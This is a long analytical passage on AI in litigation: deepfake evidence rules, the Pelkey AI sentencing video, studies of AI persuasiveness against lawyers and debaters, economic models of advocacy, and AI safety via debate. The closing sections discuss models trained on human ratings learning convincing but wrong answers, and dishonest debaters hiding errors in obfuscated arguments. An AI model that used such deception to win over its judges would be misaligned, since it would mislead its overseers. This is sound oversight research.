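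Draft Rule 901(c) would stop a bare accusation from triggering an inquiry by the judge, but it would not directly stop a lawyer from telling jurors that they can't believe anything they see. The committee thought judges already had the means to deal with this. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a defendant wanted to show the jury how easy it is to fake a text message, without connecting this to the messages in the case. The trial judge forbade the demonstration as likely to confuse the jury, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a lawyer told jurors, with no basis, that the other side's videos were "manufactured", and the judge threw out the verdict the lawyer had won.

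Canadian judges have similar guidance. In *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, Kyla Lee (2026) reports that they should neither accept a claim of fabrication just because deepfake technology exists nor dismiss it without consideration. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario court agreed that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

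Judges can discipline a lawyer who makes the argument, but they can do little about a juror who already believes it. A stricter test might help if jurors knew that a judge had examined a disputed recording before they heard it, but that knowledge might also lead them to trust the recording too much.

### Where the drafts stand

In May 2026 the committee sent neither draft out for public comment. Instead it planned a conference with technical experts and practising lawyers at its autumn meeting, which Lexvisio's *federal rules committee still reviewing ai expert witnesses* (2026) dates to 15 October. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, participants would discuss whether the two rules are necessary and, if so, how to make them workable.

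No formal decision from that meeting appears to be public, but Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project amid concerns about the burden on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI. Neither rule is in force, and judges still apply Rules 702 and 901 as they are.

The committee had hoped to keep a finished Rule 901(c) in reserve until deepfakes became common, but this would save less time than it seems to. Furman told members that even if they published the draft in the summer of 2026, it could not take effect before December 2028. Missing that summer pushes the date to December 2029 at the earliest, which fits the estimate in Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) that Rule 707 was more than three years away. If the committee waits until deepfakes are common, federal judges will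 have to handle them under the old rule for at least two years.

### The Pelkey video

Neither draft would cover the Arizona video, because nobody offered it as proof or pretended that it was real. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. At the sentencing in 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI version of her brother addressed the court. It began by explaining that it was AI, and it told Horcasitas that in another life the two men could have been friends. According to *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026), Wales wrote the words herself and hoped that they would sway the judge.

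Judge Todd Lang said from the bench, "I loved that AI." He called the forgiveness genuine and said he had not heard Pelkey ask for the maximum sentence. He then imposed the maximum, 10.5 years. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven.

Maura Grossman, a professor at the University of Waterloo, told NPR at the time that the video's impact was limited because a judge, not a jury, had watched it and because it was not evidence as such (OPB, *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses*, 2025). Horcasitas's lawyer told reporters that he had no warning that the family would use AI, according to KVIA.

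On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld Horcasitas's conviction but threw out his sentence. He had not objected at the hearing, so he had to show fundamental error, which is harder to show than ordinary error. The judges compared the video with photographs from an earlier murder case, *State v. Rose*, of a dead police officer's children at his grave. The photographs had come close to the limit of what was acceptable, but they showed a real event, whereas the video presented thoughts Wales had imagined as if her brother were speaking them.

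The state argued that the video was reliable because Wales had been close to her brother and believed he would have said these things. The judges answered that the video erased the "interpretive distance" between what the family believed and what Pelkey thought. A sister who says "I think he would have forgiven you" makes clear that she is guessing, but the figure on the screen claimed to be "a true representation" of Pelkey, and the judges held that no disclaimer could fix that. They did not object to the real footage of him in the same video.

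It is unclear how the video affected the sentence, because the AI figure forgave Horcasitas but Lang gave him more time than the prosecutors wanted. The appeal judges acknowledged that the record did not show precisely how the video had factored into the decision, but they had no doubt from Lang's remarks that it had. Those remarks also give reason to doubt that a trained judge will respond to a speaker as artificial, even when told at the outset that it is.

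Lang is due to sentence Horcasitas again. Wales told Gault that she is prepared to stand up and read the same script herself.

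## How persuasive AI-written legal argument is to human readers

Judge Lang praised the Pelkey video's message of forgiveness but still imposed the maximum sentence. People can admire an argument without acting on it, so an experiment that measures only admiration provides little evidence of how AI-written argument affects court decisions.

Suppose two lawyers each draft the employer's brief in the late employment claim, one with AI and one without. Researchers could measure four things, and the invented results in the last column could all be true at once.

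| Measure | What the reader does | AI brief compared with the other |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Picks the better brief | 75% of readers pick the AI brief |
| Perceived quality | Scores each brief | 8 out of 10, against 7 |
| Change of mind | Estimates, before and after reading, the chance that she sued too late | Rises from 60% to 66%, against 64% |
| Effect on a ruling | Decides the motion | Employer wins 61 times in 100, against 60 |

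Most readers may prefer a brief even when it is only slightly better, and a small shift in a judge's estimate changes the ruling only when the case is close. Reader preferences, shifts in estimates and changed rulings don't show whether the reader reached the right answer, so accuracy needs a separate test.

### Contracts professors compare answers

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues, 2026), the best-known study of legal readers, measured preference. Sixteen US law professors wrote 40 questions that a contracts student might ask, along with their own answers. They then compared a human answer with an AI answer 2,918 times, without knowing which was which, and preferred the AI answer 75.33% of the time. The models did about as well as the best professor in the group, so the 75% describes how they compare with a typical professor.

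The professors also flagged 3.53% of the AI answers as harmful, compared with 12.06% of the human ones. A flag means a professor thought the answer could mislead a student, which is weaker evidence than a confirmed error. Still, the lower rate is some evidence that the professors didn't prefer the AI answers just because they read smoothly. Stanford's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* reports that the researchers matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure. According to ThePrint, writing style, length and clarity explained little of the preference, and AI also did better on hypotheticals, which ask a student to apply a rule to new facts.

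Sarath Sanga, a Yale professor and co-author, told Stanford that the study tested whether AI can meet the standard lawyers use to judge each other's arguments, and that it can. That is a fair reading for short, impartial explanations of contract law, such as telling a student when a promise becomes binding. A lawyer writing a brief, however, has to argue for one side, deal with the facts that hurt it, and keep the argument consistent over many pages.

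The subject matter also favoured the models. Textbooks and lecture notes cover basic contract law extensively, while a brief depends on the record of one dispute and often on little-known cases, where models are most likely to invent something. The professors were not deciding a case, and no opponent pointed out what an answer had missed. Their judgment is good evidence that AI can explain contract law to an expert's satisfaction, but only weak evidence of how persuasive its briefs would be.

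### Scores for longer legal writing

Studies of longer documents have mostly measured perceived quality, with less favourable results for AI. In 2023, Curran, Levy and colleagues added four GPT-4 essays to those being marked for a graduate legal theory exam at the University of Melbourne (*Persuasive Legal Writing Using Large Language Models*, 2024). The graders did not know that any of the essays were AI-written. On average the AI essays passed but scored below those of honours students. They were fairly well structured and argued, but weak on accurate knowledge. Four essays from a three-year-old model are weak evidence of how current systems perform, but the blind marking is worth copying in future studies.

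*Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) came closer to court work. Several models and a human expert each drafted a consumer complaint for a client who got food poisoning from a restaurant drink with an insect in it. Evaluators rated the human draft just behind Claude 3's, a 2024 Anthropic model, for comprehensiveness and accuracy. They praised the human draft for its "strategic framing" and attention to detail. Because only one human expert took part, the result may reflect that person's ability as much as that of lawyers in general.

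Myron Moskovitz, who directs a team of former appeal judges and court research attorneys in California, sees a similar division in appeals. In *Are AI-generated briefs persuasive?* (Moskovitz, 2026), he says AI writes well-researched, logically organised briefs, but he considers experienced appellate lawyers better at strategy, persuasion and anticipating the human factors that can influence judges. This is a practitioner's opinion, and he has a commercial interest in it because his team sells the skills he says AI is worse at. It still deserves some weight because he knows the audience and because the Indian evaluators also singled out strategy.

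In *What We Lose When Lawyers Let LLMs Write*, Mukherjee and Chakrabarty (2026) ask how the spread of language models will change the training that teaches students to "think" like a lawyer. If lawyers learn to find the weak point in an argument by drafting, those who stop drafting may also become worse at judging a fluent brief, whether it comes from their own chatbot or the other side's.

The largest test on real briefs used an AI judge, so its scores don't measure how human readers respond. *BRIEFME* (Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) collected briefs from US Supreme Court cases argued between 2017 and 2024 and had models write the section headings, which in such briefs state the argument in a sentence. The judge, o3-mini, gave GPT-4o's headings an average of 4.3 out of 5 and the lawyers' own headings 3.4. The researchers had also recruited human experts as raters, but the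 experts often disagreed with each other, and some appeared to be using AI. A qualified member of the research team then reviewed both sets of ratings and found the AI judge more reliable.

An AI model's assessment of legal writing is a risky substitute for a court's. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o gave AI-written answers to a Polish legal qualifying exam far higher marks than the human examiners did. The gap was widest on the use of legal provisions and the flow of logic.

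Woo and colleagues also found weaknesses that matter more than the headings, because noticing what a brief has left out is a large part of the strategy that the human evaluators valued. When they removed one heading from a brief's table of contents, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B identified the right place for it only 18% of the time. The best search method put the correct precedent among its top five results in 31.5% of attempts. Current models would probably do better.

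### AI against champion debaters

The strongest evidence that AI can change people's minds comes from outside the law. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic.

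The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how much each group changed opinions compared with the control conversation.

| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
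| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. The AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. A judge who takes months to rule may also lose most of a first impression, but can reread the brief.

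### Where the AI's edge came from

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took around 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. To test whether length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI wait about 92 seconds and keep its messages to roughly the debaters' length. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than two points either way.

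The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims the AI made from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The researchers concluded that AI is more persuasive than humans mainly because it supplies more information in the time available.

The evidence is strong that speed and length gave the AI its lead, because the lead vanished when the researchers deliberately changed both. The evidence that the number of claims is the reason is weaker, because nobody varied it separately. Coaching raised the debaters' output by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they made fewer than five, yet they tied with the restricted AI, which made about 12. That result fits the claim-count explanation badly, though the debaters' claims may have been better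 chosen, or something besides claims may have helped them.

Claims did not have to be true to persuade, which is worrying for courts. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

### How a court differs from a chat

At the rates in the experiment, a debater would write about 320 words over six messages and an AI about 1,760. The Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure normally cap each side's main brief at 13,000 words, and lawyers have weeks to write it. A human lawyer can easily reach that limit, so the AI loses most of its advantage in speed and length. It may still fit more useful points on a page, since it can sift hundreds of cases for the ten most useful. A limit on the length of each document also does little to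 stop a litigant from filing six documents when one would be enough.

The participants in the chats heard from only one side. In court, the opponent can answer the weakest claims and expose the false ones. Neither side did so in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, though, and many litigants have no lawyer to do it for them. If both sides use equally good AI, each brief could become more persuasive while case outcomes stay about the same.

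A judge also knows more about law than a member of the public knows about policy. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more, a reduction of less than a quarter. Unlike the participants, judges can also open the cited case and usually have to write reasons that other people will read. How much these protections help depends on whether the judge has time to use them.

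The researchers say that humans might be more persuasive than AI in courtrooms, because rapport and an advocate's standing may matter more face to face. Nobody has tested this with judges.

### A simulated Supreme Court argument

The nearest thing to a test of AI oral advocacy is an experiment by Adam Unikowsky, a lawyer who argued *Williams v. Reed* before the US Supreme Court in October 2024. In July 2025 he gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs, the main precedents and some advice on how to address the justices, then asked it the questions they had asked him. He found its answers clear and responsive, and some made arguments he had not thought of. *Automating oral argument*, his account of the experiment, concludes that a robot lawyer would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate.

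Unikowsky's comparison measured perceived quality, and he was the sole evaluator and knew which answers were his own. He left out a couple of questions that made no sense after Claude's answers and tidied the transcript. Ho and Martin (2026) add in *An AI Playground for the Courts* that the audio version took substantial editing and that Claude sometimes missed the point of a question. The justices had asked their follow-up questions in response to Unikowsky's answers, so nobody pressed Claude on weaknesses in its own.

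In one test, Unikowsky asked Claude for three ways in which the Twenty-First Amendment, which ended Prohibition, supported his client's case. The amendment has nothing to do with the case, and Claude did not readily answer. When he insisted, it produced three polished paragraphs that he thought he could not have improved on in six hours. He took this as proof of quick thinking. It also shows that the model can make an irrelevant source sound relevant, which is what a judge most needs to notice. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, warned more generally in *AI in the Courtroom* that persuasive delivery does not show that an argument is correct.

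Even an excellent oral argument may change few results. Unikowsky reports that appellate lawyers generally agree that the briefs matter more, and that a lawyer with the more persuasive brief will usually win even after arguing badly.

### Readers who know that AI wrote it

This could change when readers know that AI was involved, which disclosure rules are meant to ensure. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024) asked 75 lawyers and law students to rate the correctness and language of legal documents labelled as written by a human or an AI. Participants clearly preferred the documents they believed a human had written. The researchers worry that a judge could reject a rightful claim because AI wrote the complaint.

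Hackenburg and colleagues, however, cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive to the general public. Curran and colleagues describe an experiment in which readers preferred ChatGPT's advice to that of newspaper columnists even after learning that some of the answers were not written by a human.

The findings are compatible, because a reader can rate a text lower because of its origin and still be persuaded by it. Lawyers may also be warier than the public, with good reason. Harasta and colleagues mention earlier research in which people who saw a human and an algorithm make the same mistake lost confidence in the algorithm faster. If judges react that way, a false citation will damage a brief's credibility more when its first page discloses AI use. But the lawyers in the study rated documents and did not decide cases, so the study can't show whether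 an AI label changes rulings.

### The missing evidence on rulings

No published experiment appears to have tested how judges or law clerks rule when they read complete briefs by AI and by lawyers without being told which is which. The evidence on rulings comes from real cases, where it is very hard to tell what caused the result.

*Does Lawyering Matter?*, an article in the Texas Law Review, used machine learning to predict from the parties' briefs who would win summary judgment, a ruling that decides a case without a trial. Citations to precedent were the best predictor, ahead of writing style. This could be because good research wins cases, which would favour an AI that searches well. The citations could also reflect the strength of the case, since a lawyer with a strong case has more helpful precedents to cite and would probably have won with a worse brief.

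Success stories also don't show whether AI-written argument changed the outcome. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Help You Win in Court?* describes a Californian without a lawyer who used only AI tools to overturn a $55,000 judgment on appeal. Nobody knows whether the appeal would have succeeded with a lawyer's brief, or with a clumsy one the litigant wrote alone. Neal Katyal, who won a challenge to tariffs at the US Supreme Court, publicly credited an AI model with helping him win. In Bloomberg Government's *Katyal's Boast of AI Role in Tariff Win Draws Swift Blowback*, the law professor Mitu Gulati found it hard to imagine that oral argument had changed anybody's vote.

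The higher dismissal rate for self-represented plaintiffs' AI-like complaints is also hard to interpret. On current evidence, AI can write short legal answers that experts prefer and can change ordinary people's minds in conversation. It is not known whether AI wins cases that a competent lawyer would have lost.

### A study that would fill the gap

Researchers could settle much of this with simulated cases, which put no real litigant at risk. They could follow earlier experiments by Spamann and Klöhn, which gave judges all the materials they would use to decide a case and varied selected details. *Judge AI* (2026) repeats those experiments with a language model in place of the human judges.

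**The cases and briefs.** The researchers would prepare eight motions, including some where the law clearly favours one side and some where experienced judges split. For each side of each motion, an experienced lawyer and an AI system would each write a brief from the same case file and under the same word limit. Several lawyers should take part, so the result does not depend on one person's talent. A third version, written by a lawyer working with AI, would be closest to how many firms now work. *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, used the same three kinds of author.

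Retired judges, law clerks and appellate lawyers would each decide all eight motions. For each motion, the researchers would randomly assign each reader an AI-written or lawyer-written brief for each side. Some readers would see AI against a lawyer and others AI against AI, which would show whether any advantage from AI disappears when both sides use it. Readers would not be told who wrote the briefs, except for a separate group who would see a label saying that AI had written one of them. The researchers would assign that label at random, whether or not it was true, to separate its effect from that of the writing.

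Half of the briefs would contain three planted errors: an invented case, a false quotation and a real case that does not support the point. The human and AI versions would have the same errors in equivalent places. Readers would have a legal database and a realistic time limit, say three hours per motion. They would learn about the errors only afterwards, because a warning would make them check more carefully than they normally do. The researchers would separately count any other errors the lawyers and the AI made.

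Each reader would estimate the right outcome after reading the case file and again after each brief, then rule and give short reasons, which would show whether the decision relied on a planted error. Readers would give their scores and preferences last.

Quality scores would need several readers for each brief. *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and machines grade legal answers, reports that when 17 US law professors marked the same essays, one professor's grades had a correlation of 0.58 with the others', where 1 is perfect agreement. If that is the reliability of a single reader, the average of three readers' scores would have a reliability of about 0.81 by the Spearman-Brown formula.

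To measure accuracy, a panel of specialists with unlimited time would first decide which side should win the clear cases. The invented figures below show how often readers might rule correctly in two scenarios, one where AI briefs inform them and one where the briefs merely persuade them.

| Who has the AI brief | AI informs the reader | AI only persuades |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 80% | 80% |
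| The side that should win | 88% | 88% |
| The side that should lose | 79% | 72% |

In the middle column, AI mostly helps the side with the better case, so readers are right more often. In the last column, it helps both sides equally, so the average stays at 80% and the result depends more on who has the better tool. Researchers who measured only persuasion could mistake one pattern for the other, because the AI brief helps its own side in both.

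The study would have to be large. Suppose an AI brief raised a side's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. Researchers would need about 7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.1², or 384 rulings with each kind of brief, to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. To detect an effect half that size, they would need about 1,560 with each. If 120 readers each decided eight motions, the study would produce 960 rulings, enough for the larger effect with some allowance for each reader's habits. At three hours per ruling and $300 an hour, the reading alone would cost $864,000. By comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues paid most of their participants about £12 an hour for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes.

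## When opposing advocates help a judge find the truth

Common-law courts relied on opposing lawyers long before anyone could test the practice in an experiment. The usual defence is that each side exposes what the other gets wrong or leaves out, so the judge learns more than either side wanted to admit. Economists have worked out when this should happen. Since 2018, computer scientists have studied a similar arrangement in which AI systems argue before a human judge.

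### When the parties can hide evidence but not forge it

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts published one of the main economic models of advocacy in 1986. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains that the parties in that model know the facts from the start and can conceal evidence but can't falsify it.

Suppose an employer has a courier's record showing which day between 1 and 10 March a dismissal letter arrived. The earlier the date, the stronger the employer's argument that the former employee sued too late. An employer whose record shows 1 March will produce it, so if the employer produces nothing, a judge who understands its motives will rule out 1 March. An employer whose record shows 2 March then does better to produce it than to let the judge assume a later date. The same reasoning applies to each later date until only an employer whose record shows 10 March has no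 reason to produce it. If the employer stays silent, the judge can therefore infer that the letter arrived on 10 March.

This depends on the judge knowing that the record exists and asking why the employer withheld it. A less sceptical judge learns only what somebody presents, so the opponent matters more. The employee wants the judge to know about a late delivery, and she may have kept the envelope as proof. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives the general condition that the full truth is revealed if, whatever it is, at least one party wants it known. Two parties with opposite interests often meet this condition, but the one who would benefit from the truth must also be able to prove it.

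A fabricated citation violates the assumption that nobody can falsify evidence. Vaccari (2023) notes that a decision-maker can rely on two well-informed opponents when misreporting is prohibitively difficult, and studies what happens when it isn't. AI makes it easier to misreport the law, but exposing a misdescribed case still takes a lot of work.

Competition can even reduce what people learn. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two drug companies can each reveal how well their own drug works. If neither does, each sells to 25% of customers. If only one does, its share falls to 20% and its rival's rises to 40%. If both do, each gets 34%. Each company sells more by staying quiet, whatever its rival does, so customers learn nothing. The result changes if each company can also reveal the facts about its rival's drug. US courts give litigants a similar power through discovery, in which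 each side can demand documents from the other.

### Why two partisans may search more than one neutral investigator

In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the parties already have their evidence. In practice, somebody has to look for it, and *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) asks whom a decision-maker should hire to do so. The decision-maker can't observe how hard anyone searches and can base pay only on the final decision. There may be good evidence for one side, both or neither. If both sides have evidence, or neither does, the decision-maker leaves things as they are.

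Suppose searching for evidence costs $1,000 per side, and each search has a 40% chance of finding something. A neutral investigator gets a bonus only if the decision changes. Searching one side gives a 40% chance of the bonus. Searching both raises it to 48%, because if both searches succeed, the two findings cancel out and the investigator looks as if they had found nothing. The second search adds only eight percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $12,500 to make that search worthwhile. The decision-maker then pays $6,000 on average for $2,000 of work.

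With two advocates, each gets a bonus only if the decision goes their way. Each has a 24% chance of finding evidence while the other finds none, so a bonus of about $4,170 is enough to make both search. The decision-maker pays an average of $2,000 in total, a third of what the same evidence would otherwise cost.

The result depends heavily on how people are paid. A salaried judge who investigates a case doesn't earn more for changing the status quo, and may look for evidence on both sides out of professional pride or fear of being overturned on appeal. The model fits a French investigating judge much less well than a lawyer who is paid only after winning. It also assumes nobody can forge evidence.

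Beniers and colleagues extended the model to advocates who search one after the other, as lawyers do when one side files a motion and the other replies. If both search at once and one finds something early, the other may give up, since the best it can still get is a draw. When they take turns, the decision-maker can offer the second advocate a reward for a draw. This makes a full search cheaper but slows the decision.

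Other economists disagree about which system is better. Shin, in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, found that hearing from the parties is better than investigating alone, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, Shin gave the two advocates two independent pieces of information and the investigator only one, which favours the advocates. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, modelled an adversarial judge who compares the most favourable evidence from each side and a neutral investigator who averages a whole sample. They found that neither system was always better, because the parties know more but the investigator is unbiased.

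Researchers have run only a few laboratory comparisons of adversarial and inquisitorial systems. *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000) tested Shin's prediction that decision-makers in the two systems would respond in systematically different ways when the decisive facts never came out. Judges must still rule in such cases. Other experiments have asked which procedure people prefer. *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* (Crombag, 2003) reports that participants always chose the adversarial one, whatever system they were used to at home. That is good evidence that people like having their own advocate, but it doesn't show that the procedure finds more of the truth.

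### One false claim among a hundred

Suppose a filing makes 100 claims, one of which is false, and the judge has time to check five. The filer loses if the judge finds the false claim. The table shows how much the outcome depends on the opponent.

| The opponent | What the judge checks | Chance of finding the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Five claims at random | 5% |
| Capable, and points to the false claim | That claim | 100% |
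| Weaker, and can only say which 20 claims contain the error | Five of the 20 | 25% |
| Misled by the filer's AI tool, and objects to five true claims | Those five | 0% |
| Raises fifty false alarms as well as the real objection | Five of the 51 objections | 9.8% |

A capable opponent saves the judge a lot of work, even if the opponent is dishonest, because the judge only has to recognise an error once the opponent points it out. If the opponent points to a true claim instead, the judge checks it, finds nothing wrong and still has four checks left.

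An opponent who uses the same AI tool as the filer can be worse than no opponent. If the tool treats an invented case as real for both sides, the opponent accepts it and directs the judge's attention to other issues. The tool won't mislead the opponent every time. If it does so 80% of the time and the opponent finds the error the rest of the time, the judge finds it 20% of the time, which is better than checking at random but far below what a judge would expect from two well-funded law firms. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, both sides filed invented cases and neither reported the other's.

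False alarms are a problem because an AI model can write fifty objections almost as quickly as one. Gentzkow and Kamenica exclude this problem from their model by assuming that nobody can drown out useful information with useless messages. A court could limit each side to five objections, which would solve the problem if the opponent knew which objection was strongest. But if software had produced fifty false objections and one real one, and the opponent picked five at random without reading them, the chance of including the real one would be 9.8%. Making parties pay for bad objections would give them a reason to read their objections before filing.

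The example leaves out errors of omission. If the filer omits a binding case, the judge could check all 100 claims without discovering it, so the opponent has to do some research as well as check the filing.

### Debate between AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using an AI opponent in much the same way, as a form of scalable oversight. The proposal addresses a problem that begins in training, when developers often have people rate a model's answers and then adjust the model to earn higher ratings. If the raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, the model may learn to give convincing answers even when they are wrong.

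Irving and colleagues propose training AI systems through debate. Two systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks a winner. The proposal depends on their claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, training both systems to win should teach them to tell the truth from the start, because a capable opponent would expose a lie. After training, people can use the answers without holding a debate each time.

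Their example about prime numbers shows how a judge can settle a large question by checking a small part of it. Suppose a system called Alice says there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million, when there are 78,498. Her opponent, Bob, asks her for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her two counts add up to 78,500, at least one must be wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, and Alice has to split that range in half again. After at most 20 rounds, they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check Alice's addition in each round and then whether that last number is prime.

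Irving and colleagues proved that, with optimal play, debate lets a polynomial-time judge correctly decide any question in PSPACE. A polynomial-time judge is one whose work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. PSPACE is the set of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer using an amount of memory that grows in the same limited way, however long the calculation takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in the board game Go when the number of turns is limited. With a single adviser, the same judge could only handle questions whose answers come with a proof short enough to check.

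"Optimal play" is a very strong assumption because it requires both debaters to always find the best possible statement, however much computing that takes. The judge must also decide the last small point correctly. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and give reasons why human judges might fall short of its ideal. For example, people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. A dispute about an advanced proof might also end with a step full of terms the judge has never seen, although someone with basic logic can sometimes tell whether such a step follows.

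A newer paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), shows how little the judge may need to read. Alice writes out every step of a calculation, and Bob either accepts it or points to one mistake. The judge reads only the location Bob gives and the values at that step. For a calculation with about a million steps, that is 23 yes-or-no values, 20 for the location and three for the step. Doubling the number of steps adds only one more. This result is the closest mathematical counterpart to the capable opponent in the 100-claim example, and it also assumes all-powerful debaters. But each step in the calculation is a simple logical operation, while one legal claim may take an hour to check.

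### Errors that neither side can locate

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe tests of debate in which people played every role. Many of the tests used physics questions. They found ways to counter several tricks that dishonest debaters used, such as vague answers and ambiguous wording, but did not solve the obfuscated-arguments problem. In this problem, a dishonest debater can build a long argument that both sides know is wrong, although neither knows where the mistake is.

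Their simplest illustration uses a very large number that mathematicians know is not prime, though nobody can find its factors. The dishonest debater says it has no factor below some value X, and none above X. One of those statements must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which, because that would require solving a problem hard enough to protect secret messages. Splitting the range further doesn't help, because the claim about each smaller range looks plausible and the honest debater still has to guess which one is false.

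In human debates, the dishonest side could build such arguments without special mathematics. The debater picks a supporting claim that sounds reasonable and has about a 50% chance of being true even if the final answer is wrong, then supports it with other claims of the same kind. After many steps, the argument probably contains a false claim, but the debater doesn't know which one.

If the filing with 100 claims is like this, the opponent can only tell the judge that each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong. The judge is back to checking five at random, with a 5% chance of finding the error. An honest filer's long, correct argument may look the same to the judge, since an opponent can always insist that there must be a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges could trust an argument only if random checking would find its flaws, either because the argument is short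 or because it would take many errors to make the conclusion wrong.

Honest debaters can't always avoid long arguments. An expert may know an answer from years of experience but need hundreds of steps to justify it to someone without that experience. Similarly, Brown-Cohen noted in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) that a calculation may be short in a form an AI can judge but impossibly long in a form a person can judge.

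### Debate rules that try to solve the problem

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) dropped the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. Under their rules, the honest side can win with not much more effort than it takes to solve the problem, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements also stays fixed as the problem grows. In their example, a model drafts a contract, and a person might review the same small number of sentences whether the contract has ten pages or a thousand.

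In return, the honest side must be able to write out all of its reasoning in steps that a person could check. This avoids the obfuscated-arguments problem by excluding questions whose full explanation would be too long. Many legal claims would qualify, because lawyers already have to give reasons and cite sources, but an expert's judgement about whether a signature looks forged might not.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which Alice breaks her argument into parts and Bob estimates the chance that each part is true. Bob no longer has to find the mistake. Alice earns points by choosing a part where his estimate is wrong and saying whether it is too high or too low.

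Suppose Alice defends the filing, and both debaters know that one of its 100 claims is false but not which one. Bob can say that the conclusion is wrong and that each quarter of the argument has a 75% chance of being sound. Alice picks a quarter, without knowing whether it contains the false claim, and divides it again. By the time they reach a single claim, Bob rates it 99% likely to be true. It probably is true, so his estimate is off by only one percentage point and Alice gains almost nothing.

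Bob's effort stays comparable to Alice's only if she divides the argument into a few parts at a time. The proof includes a factor that grows eightfold with each added part, from 512 for three parts to about a billion for ten. The guarantee that Bob can beat a dishonest Alice also holds on average over many questions, so it would give little assurance to a litigant with one case.

Alice can win with a true argument only if it is stable, meaning that small errors in the parts have a limited effect on the conclusion. An argument has a stability value of 4 if its conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong when each part has at most a 1% chance of being wrong. An argument that needs all 100 of its claims to be true has a value of 100, because a 1% chance of error in each could make the conclusion certain to fail. These rules would therefore give little help to an honest filer whose case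 took that form. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that some correct but unstable arguments will lose, since the rules provide no way to distinguish them from false ones. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem that came from the first version's definition of stability.

They suggest that legal arguments will usually be stable because each combines many pieces of uncertain evidence. That seems right for a dispute over whether a manager was biased, where one unreliable email may not matter much. It fits less well when a party must prove every element of a claim, or when the case depends on a single fact, such as the date a letter arrived.

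### Debate theory in late 2026

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents simpler rules that work for the same kinds of question. Alice breaks her claim into parts and says which are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses. Otherwise, he picks one part to examine further, using probabilities calculated according to the rules.

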